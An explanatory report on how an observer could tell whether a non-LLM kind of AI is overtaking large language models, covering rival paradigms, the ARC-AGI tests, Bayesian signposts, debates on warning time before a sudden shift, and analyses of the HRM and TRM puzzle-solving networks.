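# Signs that another kind of AI is overtaking large language models

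## What large language models are and what could overtake them

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that its developers first train to predict text and then refine, usually by reinforcement learning, so that it answers questions, reasons and carries out tasks. Today's most capable general-purpose AI systems, known as frontier models, are LLMs. Some researchers expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can learn any skill a person can, to come from a different kind of system, such as one with an algorithm closer to the brain's or one that learns by trial and error with no human text. This report describes what an outside observer would see if they are right and such a rival has begun to pull ahead.

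It is hard to tell whether another kind of AI is overtaking LLMs, because LLMs and their rivals share methods, and a system can be ahead in one sense while far behind in another.

### From predicting text to reasoning

Pretraining is the first stage of training and supplies most of an LLM's knowledge. Developers gather an enormous body of text, split it into tokens (words or pieces of words) and train the network to predict each token from the ones before it. Its predictions are random at first. After each batch of them, a procedure called gradient descent slightly adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that set the strength of the connections between its units, to reduce the prediction error, which researchers call the loss. The network learns some grammar and geography without anyone programming them in, because both lower the loss on sentences such as "The capital of Kenya is Nairobi."

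The resulting model can continue almost any text but has no particular tendency to be useful. Developers use reinforcement learning to make it more useful. The model attempts a task, receives a reward or doesn't, and the training procedure adjusts its parameters to make rewarded behaviour more likely. At first the rewards came mainly from people who rated answers. Developers now increasingly use tasks with answers that a program can check, such as coding problems and mathematical proofs. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an overview of the field in the AI publication Transformer, credits training on such tasks with much of the recent progress in reasoning, coding and computer use.

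After that the parameters stay fixed, but developers can still get better answers by letting the model compute for longer each time someone uses it. A reasoning model does this by writing out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering. This can get expensive. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues report in *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) that a preview of OpenAI's o3 model solved 76% of a set of grid puzzles at an estimated $200 per puzzle, and 88% at about $20,000 per puzzle.

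Scaling means improving a model mainly by using more parameters, more data and more compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train or run it), while leaving the method largely unchanged. For years the word nearly always referred to pretraining. In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a series of AI tests, dates the dominance of pretraining scaling to 2019–2024 and treats compute used at answering time as a second thing to scale. Developers can also scale reinforcement learning. A rival should therefore be compared with more than a bare pretrained network, because hardly anyone uses one.

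### The main rivals

In Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander offers a family tree for thinking about how different a rival to LLMs has to be. The line that leads to today's LLMs runs from the neural networks of the 1950s through modern deep learning (2010) and the transformer, the architecture behind LLMs (2017), to chatbots refined with human feedback (2022) and models that reason at length (2024). A rival may branch off at any of these points, and the later it does, the more it will look like just another LLM.

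Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, has described a rival to large language models called brain-like AGI, which would use learning algorithms similar in kind to those of the human brain. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* summarises Byrnes's picture of the brain as two interacting systems. A learning subsystem adjusts itself through experience during the animal's lifetime, and a mostly hardwired steering subsystem supplies the goals and rewards that shape the learning. No known algorithm works quite this way. The closest, at least in the respects that bear on safety, is what Byrnes calls actor-critic model-based reinforcement learning in *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety series just finished*, in which one component chooses actions, another estimates how well things are going, and a learned model predicts what is likely to happen. Nobody has built brain-like AGI.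 Byrnes regards it as a danger to prepare for and expects it to look unimpressive until shortly before it becomes very powerful.

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, wants to keep using deep learning but objects to having models predict raw data, as LLMs do with tokens and video generators do with pixels. His Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA) compresses what it observes into an abstract description and predicts how that description will change. At a road junction, it could ignore flickering leaves and keep track of a lorry. A system with such a world model could simulate actions before choosing one. A robot running Meta's V-JEPA 2 learned to move specific objects on command without having seen them before, Transformer reports, though such simulation still works only for fairly short and specific tasks.

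David Silver, who led reinforcement learning research at DeepMind until 2026, wants to build AI that learns entirely by trial and error, without human data. The precedent is AlphaZero, a 2017 DeepMind program that beat the best specialised chess software without training on human games. LLM developers also use reinforcement learning, but they apply it to a network already trained on a large share of what people have written.

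Neurosymbolic systems join neural networks to explicit rules, programs or graphs of concepts that a person can read. Purely symbolic AI dominated the field fifty years ago but proved brittle, because experts could not put everything they knew into rules. Its defenders now want to combine it with LLMs. Yuan Cao, a former DeepMind scientist who runs the startup Unreasonable Labs, argues that an LLM alone can only recombine what it has stored and needs a symbolic procedure to arrive at new concepts. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, by Case and Danger, describes a small working example. It pairs a neural solver with AlexNot, a solver with no neural network that searches for a compact program to reproduce the examples in a puzzle. The pair did better than either solver alone.

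Small recursive networks differ from the other candidates because they already exist, work well on puzzles and do little else. Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, presents the Tiny Recursive Model, which has two layers and 7 million parameters and makes up for its small size by going over the same problem repeatedly. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a technical report on that year's contest, describes the procedure. The network works with the question, a draft answer and a scratch state. It updates the scratch state several times using the question and the draft, then uses the result to revise the draft. It repeats this cycle up to 16 times, so it can correct earlier mistakes.

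People sometimes call all of these approaches "non-scaling" because their gains should come from a different algorithm or architecture, but the developers of several plan to make them very large. Oliver Cameron, whose startup Odyssey builds world models, told Transformer that today's versions are "sort of GPT-2 equivalents". GPT-2 was an OpenAI model about a hundredth the size of its successor. World models will need far more data to make a similar jump, and startups already pay people to film themselves cooking and doing laundry. Learning from experience can require even more data: Waymo's driving system has covered more than 200 million real miles and billions of simulated ones. An enormous data centre devoted to world models would therefore not be evidence against a shift away from large language models.

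LLMs also improve without scaling. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines software progress as a fall in the training compute needed to reach a given capability, through better algorithms or data. Much of this progress happens within LLMs, and an LLM that takes less compute to train is not a different kind of AI.

### The ARC-AGI tests

Much of the evidence about rivals comes from a single series of tests, which François Chollet began with *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). Chollet argued that developers could make a system skilled at almost any particular task with enough training data, so skill was poor evidence of intelligence. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system turns limited experience into new skill, and offered a set of puzzles that nobody could practise for.

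An ARC-AGI-1 puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, typically two to five. In each pair an unstated rule turns the input grid into the output grid, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a fresh input. Real grids run up to 30 by 30 cells in ten colours. In this 3-by-3 toy version, letters stand for colours and dots for empty cells:

```
Example 1            Example 2            Test
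B . .     . . .      . . R     . . .      G . .
. . .  →  . . .      . B .  →  . . .      B . R  →  ?
. . .     B . .      . . .     . B R      . . .
```

Example 1 fits many rules. For instance, the grid could flip upside down, or everything could move down two cells. Example 2 rules out both, because the blue cell starts in the middle row and ends at the bottom. A flip would have left it in the middle row, and a two-cell move would have pushed it off the grid. The remaining rule is that colored cells fall. In the test grid, blue and red drop to the bottom row and green lands on top of blue.

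Neither example showed one block resting on another. A person works out that case from a sense that objects are solid. Chollet permits this sort of prior knowledge, along with counting, simple geometry and the idea of a goal, but not language or facts about the world. The solver must construct the whole output grid, including its height and width, and gets no credit for an attempt with even one wrong cell.

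ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, keeps the format but makes the rules harder. Chollet and colleagues found that entries in the 2020 contest that mostly tried out huge numbers of candidate programs together solved 49% of the secret puzzles. This was a weakness in the older puzzles, because that method relies more on computing power than on insight. The newer puzzles use larger grids, more objects and several rules that interact or depend on context. In the toy puzzle, blocks might fall only when a grey cell sits in the corner and rise otherwise, changing colour according to a key elsewhere in the grid. At least two members of the public solved every puzzle in the test, and people needed 2.7 minutes on average.

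ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, replaces the puzzles with simple games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid in 16 colours and, depending on the game, can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or what counts as winning. In a game version of the toy puzzle, the player would have to press keys to discover that blocks fall, and then work out that the level ends when, for instance, blocks of the same colour lie in one column. Later levels build on what the player learned in earlier ones.

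The score depends on how many actions the AI takes compared with people who were also new to the game. If a mid-ranking human tester finishes a level in 10 actions and the AI needs 20, the AI gets (10/20)², or 25%, for that level. If it needs 100, it gets 1%. Later levels carry more weight. *ARC-AGI-3* counts only moves that affect the game, so thinking for longer doesn't lower the score. The test therefore measures sample efficiency, meaning how little experience a system needs to reach a given level of skill. A system could come top while using vastly more compute than its competitors.

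### Four things "overtaking" could mean

Winning one test is the weakest sense of "overtaking". Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model did this in 2025, when it scored higher on the first two ARC-AGI tests than most LLMs of the time with less than 0.01% of their parameters. But chess engines have always beaten LLMs at chess, and people don't consider them a route to AGI. A win is more interesting when the system was not built for the test. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best results on ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 had passed 90% by December 2026. That leaves less room to win by score alone, so a system's size and cost now matter more than its score.

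A rival could instead give more capability per unit of compute. If an LLM needs 10²⁴ operations to reach some level and the rival needs 10²², the rival has a hundredfold advantage. That advantage may not apply to both training and use, because a system that needs little compute to train can need a lot to run. The ratio can also change with size, so a method well ahead in small experiments can fall behind in large ones. Even so, this is probably the most useful sense of overtaking for forecasting, because anyone with money can buy compute and turn such an advantage into capability.

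Most people take "overtaking" to mean that one system, or one family of systems, does better than the best LLMs at writing software, proving theorems, operating a computer and many other tasks. Rivals start at a disadvantage in this broad comparison because pretraining on text gives an LLM some knowledge of nearly every subject, whereas a learner in the style of AlphaZero would have to learn each subject from nothing. Such a learner could have the better learning algorithm and still lose these comparisons for a long time.

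Whether another kind of AI displaces LLMs depends on what the leading labs choose to build, and business affects that choice as much as science does. Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten that labs will not risk a new paradigm while LLMs still improve with scale, and that if the improvement stops, they will spend a few months trying proposals they already have. On this view, a better method could go unused for years. However, OpenAI recently hired Noam Shazeer, a co-author of the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, to study new architectures. A lab might also switch methods without announcing it and keep the product's name.

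### Mixtures

It can be unclear whether an LLM with a new memory system counts as another kind of AI. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a mild case. The company changed only the harness, the software around a model that feeds it observations, stores its notes and carries out its actions, so that its GPT-5.6 Sol model kept its earlier reasoning between turns and compressed long histories. The result was still an LLM, with better notes. But suppose the memory were a separate network that kept learning from each day's work, and most of the gain came from that network. The product would still contain an LLM, and its maker would probably still call it one, but the advance would be much closer to what Byrnes and Silver have in mind.

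LLMs can also adopt an idea from a rival approach without any change to their design. While playing the ARC-AGI-3 games, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote short algebraic notes for itself on the objects, the rules and its planned moves. When testers let it run code, it built maze solvers and planners for individual games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* calls the notes symbolic world models, which are close to what the critics thought LLMs lacked. This habit appears to have come from ordinary LLM training, so it counts as evidence in favour of LLMs even though it resembles neurosymbolic AI.

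The balance between human text and reinforcement learning in training can also shift gradually. If developers kept adding reinforcement learning until human text contributed little more than a vocabulary, they would end up close to Silver's proposal, with no particular date for the change. People already disagree about how to classify reasoning systems. ARC Prize (2025), in its review of that year's contest, considers them a technology on a par with the invention of LLMs, while Alexander's family tree places them on the LLM branch. By ARC Prize's account, a shift already happened in 2024, with LLMs at the centre of the new systems.

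The practical way to decide such cases is to test the system's parts separately. If an older, weaker LLM does about as well as a frontier model once it has the new memory, the memory accounts for the result. If the gain disappears with the weaker LLM, scaling still explains much of the result. Outsiders can seldom run that experiment on a closed commercial product, so some mixed systems will stay undecided until someone rebuilds them publicly.

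## How to weigh a sign, and how much warning to expect

Even an undisputed win for a rival doesn't settle how much people should change their expectations. The newest result tends to look like the most important one, so it helps to decide in advance which observations would matter. An observation chosen this way is called a signpost.

*Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) defines a signpost as "an event or threshold that clearly indicates the changing vulnerability of an assumption". The definition is part of a planning method that RAND, an American research institute, developed for the US Army. Planners using the method write down the assumptions behind a plan, find the ones that could fail within the period it covers, and choose signposts for each. For anyone whose plans involve AI, one assumption to watch is that the most capable systems will continue to be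 LLMs.

People can hold that assumption without noticing. RAND's *Assumption-Based Planning* (2002), a later book on the method, traces many unwelcome surprises to assumptions that an organisation's leaders had forgotten they were making. Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, says that many AI safety researchers agree, when asked directly, that AI methods may change a lot before anyone builds superintelligence (an AI that figures things out much better and faster than people in nearly every field), but answer every other question as if no change were coming.

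A good example of a signpost comes from the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell, which was considering an expensive platform in the Troll gas field. The platform made sense only if gas prices stayed high. An informal agreement limited the Soviet Union to 35% of the European market, and better relations with the West could end it. Shell's planners reasoned that the Soviet Union would open up only under a certain kind of reformer, and they listed candidates, including Mikhail Gorbachev and the economist Abel Aganbegyan. In 1985 Gorbachev brought Aganbegyan to Moscow as his chief economic adviser. Shell had already worked out what this appointment would mean, though an outsider could easily have overlooked it.

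Dewar and colleagues want a signpost to be unambiguous and hard to fake. A single event is rarely unambiguous. In one future they imagined, the United Nations replaces the United States as the world's policeman, and they concluded that even UN intervention in three of the next four conflicts would not prove this was happening. A planner has to collect instances for and against, then judge. They found new weapons easier to track, because demonstrations are visible and the delay between a demonstration and a working system is fairly well known. AI demonstrations are plentiful, but there is no usual delay before a working system follows. Signs of AI progress can also be faked, since a company can tune a system to a test or publish only its best runs.

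### How much one sign should count

Bayes' rule tells an observer how far to move. Its simplest form uses odds, so a probability of 10% becomes odds of 1 to 9:

```
odds after the sign = odds before × likelihood ratio

likelihood ratio = chance of the sign if a shift is under way
                   ------------------------------------------
                   chance of the sign if no shift is under way
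```

As an illustration, suppose an observer starts with a 10% probability that a shift away from LLMs is under way. A startup then announces that its new architecture beats frontier models on a puzzle test. The observer estimates that such an announcement has a 60% chance of appearing if a shift is under way and a 40% chance if one isn't, since startups make a lot of announcements. The likelihood ratio is 60/40, or 1.5, which raises the odds from 1:9 to 1.5:9 and the probability from 10% to about 14%.

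A sign with a likelihood ratio of 10 might appear in 50% of worlds with a shift and 5% of worlds without one. An example might be an outside group reproducing a large compute advantage at several model sizes. Seeing this sign would raise the odds to 10:9 and the probability to about 53%. Both signs are at least as likely as not to appear during a shift, but they differ in how often they appear without one.

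Nobody can look up how often a sign appears before a real shift, or how often it appears when no shift follows. Deep learning and the transformer are the obvious past shifts to learn from, but two cases are too few to give a reliable frequency. The second number, the denominator of the ratio, is easier to estimate because many approaches have won on some test and led to no wider shift, with chess engines an extreme case. Anyone excited by a new result can ask how many earlier results looked much like it.

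A second sign counts in full only if it adds information that the first did not. The Tiny Recursive Model beat most LLMs of its time on both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, but the two tests use the same kind of grid puzzle, and whatever makes a small looping network good at one probably helps with the other. Suppose the prior probability of a shift is 10% and each result alone would have a likelihood ratio of 10. The first result raises the probability to about 53%. If the second would then follow in 90% of worlds with a shift and 80% of worlds without one, its ratio is 90/80, or about 1.1, and the probability rises to about 56%. Multiplying the two ratios of 10 as if the results were independent would wrongly give 92%.

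### Why a rival might look unimpressive until late

Byrnes thinks a coming shift might produce very few signs until it is nearly over, whereas the example so far is based on the assumption that signs would appear.

Humans learned farming, science and rocketry with the same brain design, which a genome of about 25,000 genes specifies along with the rest of the body. Byrnes infers from this that intelligence has a fairly simple core, located mainly in the cortex, and that LLMs lack it. Nobody has yet worked out what that core is.

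A system with this core would probably look unimpressive at first. Like AlphaZero, it would have to learn from scratch, without the head start that LLMs get from human text. LLMs would be better at everything it could do for most of its development, so it would attract little money or attention. Byrnes compares its likely status to that of probabilistic programming today, which wins on a few benchmarks and has a few commercial uses and some enthusiasts, but is ignored by most people.

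To get noticed, the system would have to do something important that LLMs can't, such as making real contributions to AI research. Byrnes argues that nearly any flaw that kept it from superintelligence would also keep it from doing that. So most of the research needed for superintelligence would be finished by the time the system impressed people. He guesses that the rest would take 0 to 30 person-years. *AI 2027*, a forecasting scenario, puts the remaining research at millions of person-years.

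Byrnes expects the new kind of AI to go from looking irrelevant to superintelligence in two years at most, and possibly in no time at all, because one training run might cross both thresholds. He sees nothing that would slow this stretch down. Developers could enlarge the system, speed it up and copy it. If they got stuck on a detail, they could consult some 100,000 papers on how the brain works. He also expects training to need very little compute, perhaps a single consumer graphics card.

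If this is right, progress in LLMs shortens the warning. A rival gets noticed by doing what LLMs can't, and LLMs can do far more now than when Byrnes published his argument in June 2025. A brain-like system that scored 60% on ARC-AGI-3 would have drawn enormous attention in the spring of 2026, but very little in December, with the best results above 90%.

Byrnes's account allows for some early signs. A system in the position of probabilistic programming would still occasionally win on a benchmark. But dozens of approaches that never become important also win on benchmarks, so those wins would have a likelihood ratio close to 1.

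### The replies to Byrnes

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, wrote the most detailed objection in the comments on *Foom & Doom 1*. New technology usually works badly before it works well. Someone should be able to train a cruder version on a huge cluster before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card, and Greenblatt expects the cruder version to automate large parts of AI research more than a year earlier. Developers might also combine it with LLMs, so that its benefits first appeared as faster progress on existing trends. Outside observers would then get a warning, but they might mistake it for an unusually good year for LLMs.

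Byrnes doubts that the mixture would work. In his example, Alice hears Bob say something she doesn't understand and asks him what he means. A module that made her repeat Bob's words in similar situations would get in the way of her learning. Greenblatt answers that LLMs do more than parrot, because training on miscellaneous code improves them at quite different tasks. He adds that developers need only find some way to benefit from human data, even if it isn't the brain's way. The history of Go supports Greenblatt here, since the original AlphaGo started from human games and only its successors did without them.

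Go also offers a rough measure of how long a system spends near human level. Greenblatt estimates that AlphaZero gained 2 to 4 standard deviations of human skill for every tenfold increase in compute. At that rate, going from a skilled amateur to far beyond the world champion would take 30 to 300 times as much compute. How much warning that gives depends on how much compute the first impressive system needs, and much of the disagreement about warning time is about that amount. Byrnes expects researchers to use something like ten H100s, a standard Nvidia AI chip, for that system. Three hundred times that is 3,000 chips, which a large lab could assign to the project in an afternoon. If the first impressive system already filled a data centre, getting 300 times as much compute would take years of construction.

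In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes (2026) compares GPT-2, which cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, with nanochat, a recent model that matches it for $73. This 600-fold fall in seven years seems to support Greenblatt, since the expensive version came long before the cheap one. Byrnes splits the fall into roughly 6× from cheaper hardware, 8× from better data, 5× from better learning algorithms and 2.5× from engineering. He expects a brain-like system to depend much less on its training data, so the 8× would not apply. He also thinks that cheap training runs would let researchers find the remaining improvements quickly. His reply is reasonable, but it depends on the low compute requirement that Greenblatt disputes. Byrnes also calls the comparison with LLMs weak evidence.

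Another commenter argued from evolution, which can only keep changes that help straight away. The brain's algorithm should therefore consist of many innovations, perhaps twenty, each useful without the later ones. Researchers who had found a few of them would have a partly working system, and the rest could take years. Somebody replied with a steam engine. Inventors developed it through a series of cruder machines that all worked, but a person copying a modern engine piece by piece may get nothing out of it until the last piece is in. I find it hard to say which applies, because it depends on the order in which researchers happen to find the pieces.​

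A more basic objection is that the better algorithm may not exist. One reader pointed out that several alternatives to the transformer, including Mamba and xLSTM, match it without clearly beating it, which suggests that most of the gains come from scale. Another answered that these designs may share a weakness because they all belong to the same broad approach. None of them is brain-like in Byrnes's sense, so we can learn little from their record about an algorithm that nobody has tried.

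In the same thread on *Foom & Doom 1*, Greenblatt, Byrnes's most thorough critic, also put numbers on the disagreement. People who expected gradual progress predicted enormous investment in AI before superintelligence, and the investment arrived. Greenblatt treats this as 2:1 evidence for the gradual view, so someone who was 90% confident in a sudden leap should drop only to about 82%. He still sees a real chance of a shift with little warning. He gives about a 10% chance to a sudden jump worth at least two years of normal progress before AI can fully automate AI research, and thinks AI safety researchers underrate this possibility. He gives about 3% to the extreme case, in which a small team with fewer than 32 H100s goes from unimpressive to superintelligent AI in under two weeks, before any larger group has built powerful AI.

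Yudkowsky and Christiano argued in 2021, before the current boom, over whether AI progress would be sudden or gradual. Greenblatt thinks much of Christiano's case for gradual progress applies to any new approach.

### Would the labs switch?

Scott Alexander thinks labs won't risk a new approach until LLMs stall, which implies a different order of events. He argues in Astral Codex Ten that new approaches have mattered because they let scaling continue after extra compute stopped improving the old ones. By this reasoning, a successor should pick up where LLMs stopped and improve at about the same rate. ChatGPT came five years after the transformer, but most of that time was spent scaling up. The data centres now exist, so a successor could develop faster.

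On this account, the sign to watch for is a stall in LLMs, and a rival's success before then means little. The transformer's history fits only partly. LSTMs, the networks it replaced, were still improving in 2017, but researchers switched because the transformer did better for the same compute and its lead grew with size. Alexander's argument also covers only the leading labs. A startup or a university group has less to lose by trying something else, and if Byrnes is right about compute, it could make a lot of progress without the leading labs' data centres. A brain-like system also wouldn't necessarily start at the level where LLMs stopped, since its ability would depend on compute differently.

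Alexander estimates the wait for the next breakthrough with Lindy's law, which bases it on the time since the last one. The rule treats today as a random moment in the gap between two breakthroughs. There is a 50% chance that we are in the second half of the gap, in which case the remaining wait is shorter than the time already gone. There is a 25% chance that we are in the last quarter, and then the wait is less than a third of it. If T years have passed:

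```
chance of a breakthrough within t years = t / (T + t)
```

Nine years after the transformer, this formula gives a median wait of nine years for an equally important advance, and a 25% chance of one within three. For an advance as important as deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, the median wait is 16 years, with a 25% chance of one within about five. He concludes that needing a new approach is no reason to expect AGI only in the distant future. But the formula also gives a 25% chance of waiting more than 27 years for an advance as important as the transformer, and more than 48 for one as important as deep learning.

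His own list of landmarks allows a rough test of the rule. In 1977, ten years after the multi-layer perceptron, an early kind of neural network, the rule would have given even odds of another landmark by 1987. The next one, deep learning, came in 2010. In 2016, the rule would have given even odds of a successor to deep learning by 2022, and the transformer arrived in 2017. Neither miss refutes the rule, which would have given a 23% chance of a wait at least as long as the first and a 14% chance of one at least as short as the second. But because the rule allows for such a wide range of waits, it doesn't help a forecaster much.

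Over short periods, the choice of starting date matters more than the shape of the formula. Alexander's list also includes reasoning models, from 2024, and someone who considers them as important as the transformer would get a median wait of two years. With a different formula, in which breakthroughs arrive at random once every nine years on average, the chance of one within three years would be 28%, close to Alexander's 25%.

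AGI may also need a different breakthrough from the next one, or a second one after it. That may be why another reply to *Foom & Doom 1*, using a different method, gives about a 20% chance of AGI within a decade if LLM progress fizzles, while Lindy's law gives a 53% chance of another advance as big as the transformer over ten years. The reply bases its estimate partly on the fact that a training run with as much compute as a human brain uses in a lifetime cost only about $200,000 in 2025.

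### How much silence reassures

By Bayes' rule, a shift becomes less likely when an expected sign fails to appear. In the example above, the startup's announcement was missing from 40% of worlds with a shift and 60% of worlds without one. Its absence therefore has a likelihood ratio of 40/60, and lowers the probability of a shift from 10% to about 7%.

Now suppose that three quarters of shifts are as quiet as Byrnes expects. In those shifts the announcement still appears 40% of the time, because unrelated startups keep making announcements, but the real rival doesn't raise that rate. In the other quarter it appears 60% of the time, as before, so 45% of all shifts show the announcement. Its absence then lowers the probability only from 10% to about 9%, and its presence raises it to 11% instead of 14%.

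The table gives these cases and three others, all illustrative and all starting from 10%.

| Sign | Appears with a shift | Appears without | Probability if seen | Probability if not seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Startup's announcement | 60% | 40% | 14% | 7% |
| The same, if most shifts are quiet | 45% | 40% | 11% | 9% |
| Reproduced compute advantage | 50% | 5% | 53% | 6% |
| The same, if developers hide half the true cases | 25% | 5% | 36% | 8% |
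| A rare but telling sign | 10% | 1% | 53% | 9% |

The last row is easy to misread. A sign can be very strong evidence of a shift even if its absence is almost no evidence against one, because most shifts would happen without it. An observer who watches only for such signs will seldom raise a false alarm but will usually be surprised when a shift happens.

Outsiders could also miss a sign because the evidence is kept secret, either by a company protecting its lead or by researchers who think the idea is dangerous. This differs from Byrnes's account, in which even the people building the system have little to see. Greenblatt notes that much of the work on making LLMs more efficient is already proprietary, and that nobody outside the labs has a good account of what changed after GPT-3. The labs would have at least as much reason to keep quiet about a replacement for LLMs.

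Secrecy can also hide several signs at once. If five independent signs like the startup's announcement were all absent, a 10% probability would fall to about 1.4%. But if a single decision to publish nothing would hide all five, their absence is little more evidence than the absence of one, and the probability falls only to about 7%. It helps to include a few signs that a company can't easily hide, such as whom it hires, much as Shell watched for an appointment in Moscow. Dewar and colleagues also advise planners to have each signpost watched by whoever is best placed to see it, which for foreign weapons may mean an intelligence agency.

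For dangers that might arrive without warning, however, Dewar and colleagues recommend that planners start hedging at once, by preparing for an assumption to fail while it still seems to hold. In the 1973 Arab-Israeli War, anti-tank weapons proved unexpectedly effective, and armies that had waited for a clear sign learned this on the battlefield. Byrnes likewise asks AI safety researchers to work on the dangers of brain-like AGI while it still looks irrelevant.

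## Tiny networks that solve ARC puzzles

In June 2025 Sapient, an AI lab in Singapore, released the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), a network with 27 million parameters that solved about 41% of the public ARC-AGI-1 test puzzles. DeepSeek R1, an LLM with 671 billion parameters, solved about 16%. Posts on X about HRM drew more than 4 million views, according to ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*.

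It was reasonable to see HRM's result as a sign of a better learning algorithm, but it is strong evidence of a shift only if a more ordinary system could not have produced it. HRM had read no text and had trained on only about a thousand puzzles. Chollet had designed the puzzles so that stored knowledge would help little. If a network 25,000 times smaller than an LLM handles unfamiliar rules better, the difference presumably lies in how it learns, and its developers could still make it bigger. Over the next year and a half, researchers studied which parts of HRM and its successor accounted for their scores, and others reached similar scores with much plainer systems.

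### From HRM to TRM

Sapient modelled HRM loosely on the brain, which processes information on several timescales at once. HRM has two modules, each a four-layer transformer. The fast module works out details. The slow module, which Sapient intended as a planner, updates once for every two updates of the fast one. An LLM writes its answer one token at a time, and a single wrong token can spoil it. HRM instead drafts the whole grid and then revises it up to 16 times.

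Jolicoeur-Martineau, who works at a Samsung AI lab in Montreal, suspected that much of this design was unnecessary. To train a looping network, developers normally trace each error back through every pass of the loop, which takes a lot of memory. Sapient traced errors back through only the last two of six passes and justified the shortcut with a theorem about networks whose internal state has stopped changing. HRM's state was still changing after so few passes, so the theorem didn't really apply.

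The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), published in October 2025, drops HRM's shortcut, planner and biological justification, and uses a single network with two layers. On Sudoku-Extreme, a set of very hard Sudokus with only 1,000 training puzzles, TRM solved 87.4%, compared with 55.0% for HRM. Putting Sapient's shortcut back cut TRM's score to 56.5%. Using two separate networks cut it to 82.4%, and using four layers with fewer passes cut it to 79.5%. It is odd that a bigger network did worse, since bigger networks usually generalise better. Jolicoeur-Martineau guesses that a larger network memorises such a small training set, though no theory supports this.

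With 7 million parameters, TRM scored 44.6% on ARC-AGI-1 and 7.8% on ARC-AGI-2. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 37.0% and 4.9%, and OpenAI's o3-mini scored 34.5% and 3.0%. But TRM never led all LLMs. In the same comparison, xAI's Grok 4 scored 66.7% and 16.0%, and a system built around Grok 4 for these puzzles scored 79.6% and 29.4%. Four months later the gap was much wider. Symbolica's *SotA ARC-AGI-2 Results with REPL Agents* (2026) reports 85.28% on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for a 350-line program that lets Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 write and run code.

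### How TRM revises an answer

TRM represents the question, draft answer and scratch state as tables of numbers called x, y and z. x holds the input grid and a label for the puzzle it belongs to. The program can translate y into colours at any point, but not z. Jolicoeur-Martineau compares z to a chain of thought, because it carries information about how the network arrived at the current draft.

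In simplified form, the procedure is:

```
y, z = fixed starting values
repeat up to 16 times:              # rounds of improvement
    repeat 3 times:
        repeat 6 times:
            z = net(x, y, z)        # work on the problem
        y = net(y, z)               # revise the answer
    if training:
        compare y with the correct grid and adjust net
        stop early if net predicts that y is correct
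output = colours decoded from y
```

The same network, `net`, does both jobs. Its input includes x only when it is updating z, which distinguishes the two jobs. Each round calls the network 21 times, so 16 rounds call it 336 times. With two layers per call, the answer goes through 672 layers of computation even though the program stores only two.

During training, the procedure compares the draft with the correct grid after each round and adjusts the network. The next round starts from the y and z that the previous round produced. This trains the network to improve drafts of every quality, including its own bad ones.

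The falling-block puzzle can serve as an example. The drafts below are invented, but they show the kind of correction the design allows:

```
x (input)     y, round 1    y, round 2    y, round 3
G . .         . . .         G . .         . . .
B . R         . . .         . . .         G . .
. . .         B . R         B . R         B . R
```

In round 1, the six updates of z might encode that coloured cells move down. The first draft of y then has blue and red on the bottom row but no green, because green would have moved into the cell that blue now occupies. In round 2, the network receives both x and the faulty draft. Green is in x but missing from y, so the update of y restores it to its original position. In round 3, z might encode that the cell under green is empty and the one below that is full, so green moves down one cell. The remaining rounds should leave the grid unchanged.

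When the network had no separate y and kept its draft in z along with its working, its accuracy on Sudoku-Extreme fell from 87.4% to 71.9%. Splitting z into several parts also lowered accuracy, to 77.6%.

### Where the scores come from

ARC Prize began its analysis of HRM by testing it on hidden puzzles. HRM solved 32% of those from ARC-AGI-1 and 2% of those from ARC-AGI-2. Its ARC-AGI-1 score was nine points lower than on the public puzzles. This drop was larger than usual but not alarming, since nobody had matched the two sets for difficulty. A system that had merely fitted the public set might have scored 10% or less on the hidden one.

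The testers then changed one part of HRM at a time and found that the brain-inspired fast and slow modules, which had attracted most of the attention, contributed very little. When they replaced these modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size and changed nothing else, the score fell by about five points at most. With a single round, there was no difference. HRM also used more compute than its replacement, which may explain some of the gap.

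The rounds of improvement contributed much more. Going from one round to two added 13 points, and going from one to eight doubled the score. Most of this benefit came from training. A model trained with up to 16 rounds but given only one at test time beat a model trained with one round by more than 15 points.

TRM behaves in much the same way. Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025), in *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, took a publicly available trained copy of TRM and decoded its draft after each recursion step. The draft was correct for 38.25% of the puzzles after the first step and 40.5% after the fourth. Running TRM for longer than in training made no difference. The invented example above therefore shows more revision than a typical ARC puzzle gets. Training on half-finished drafts seems to improve the network's first draft, which leaves little to correct during testing.

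Both systems also depend on altered copies of the puzzles. Before training, a program makes up to 1,000 copies of each puzzle by rotating, reflecting or shifting the grids and swapping colours. At test time, the network produces an answer for every copy, and the program reverses the changes and picks the most common answer. TRM scored 40.00% with this vote and 29.25% with a single attempt on the unaltered puzzle. For HRM, the copies mattered more during training than in the vote, and 300 copies worked nearly as well as 1,000.

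The copies also bring in human knowledge. Whoever wrote the program decided that a rule about red and blue cells should also work for green and yellow ones, so the network never had to learn this. Chollet allows solvers some such built-in assumptions, but they make the network's learning look more efficient than it is.

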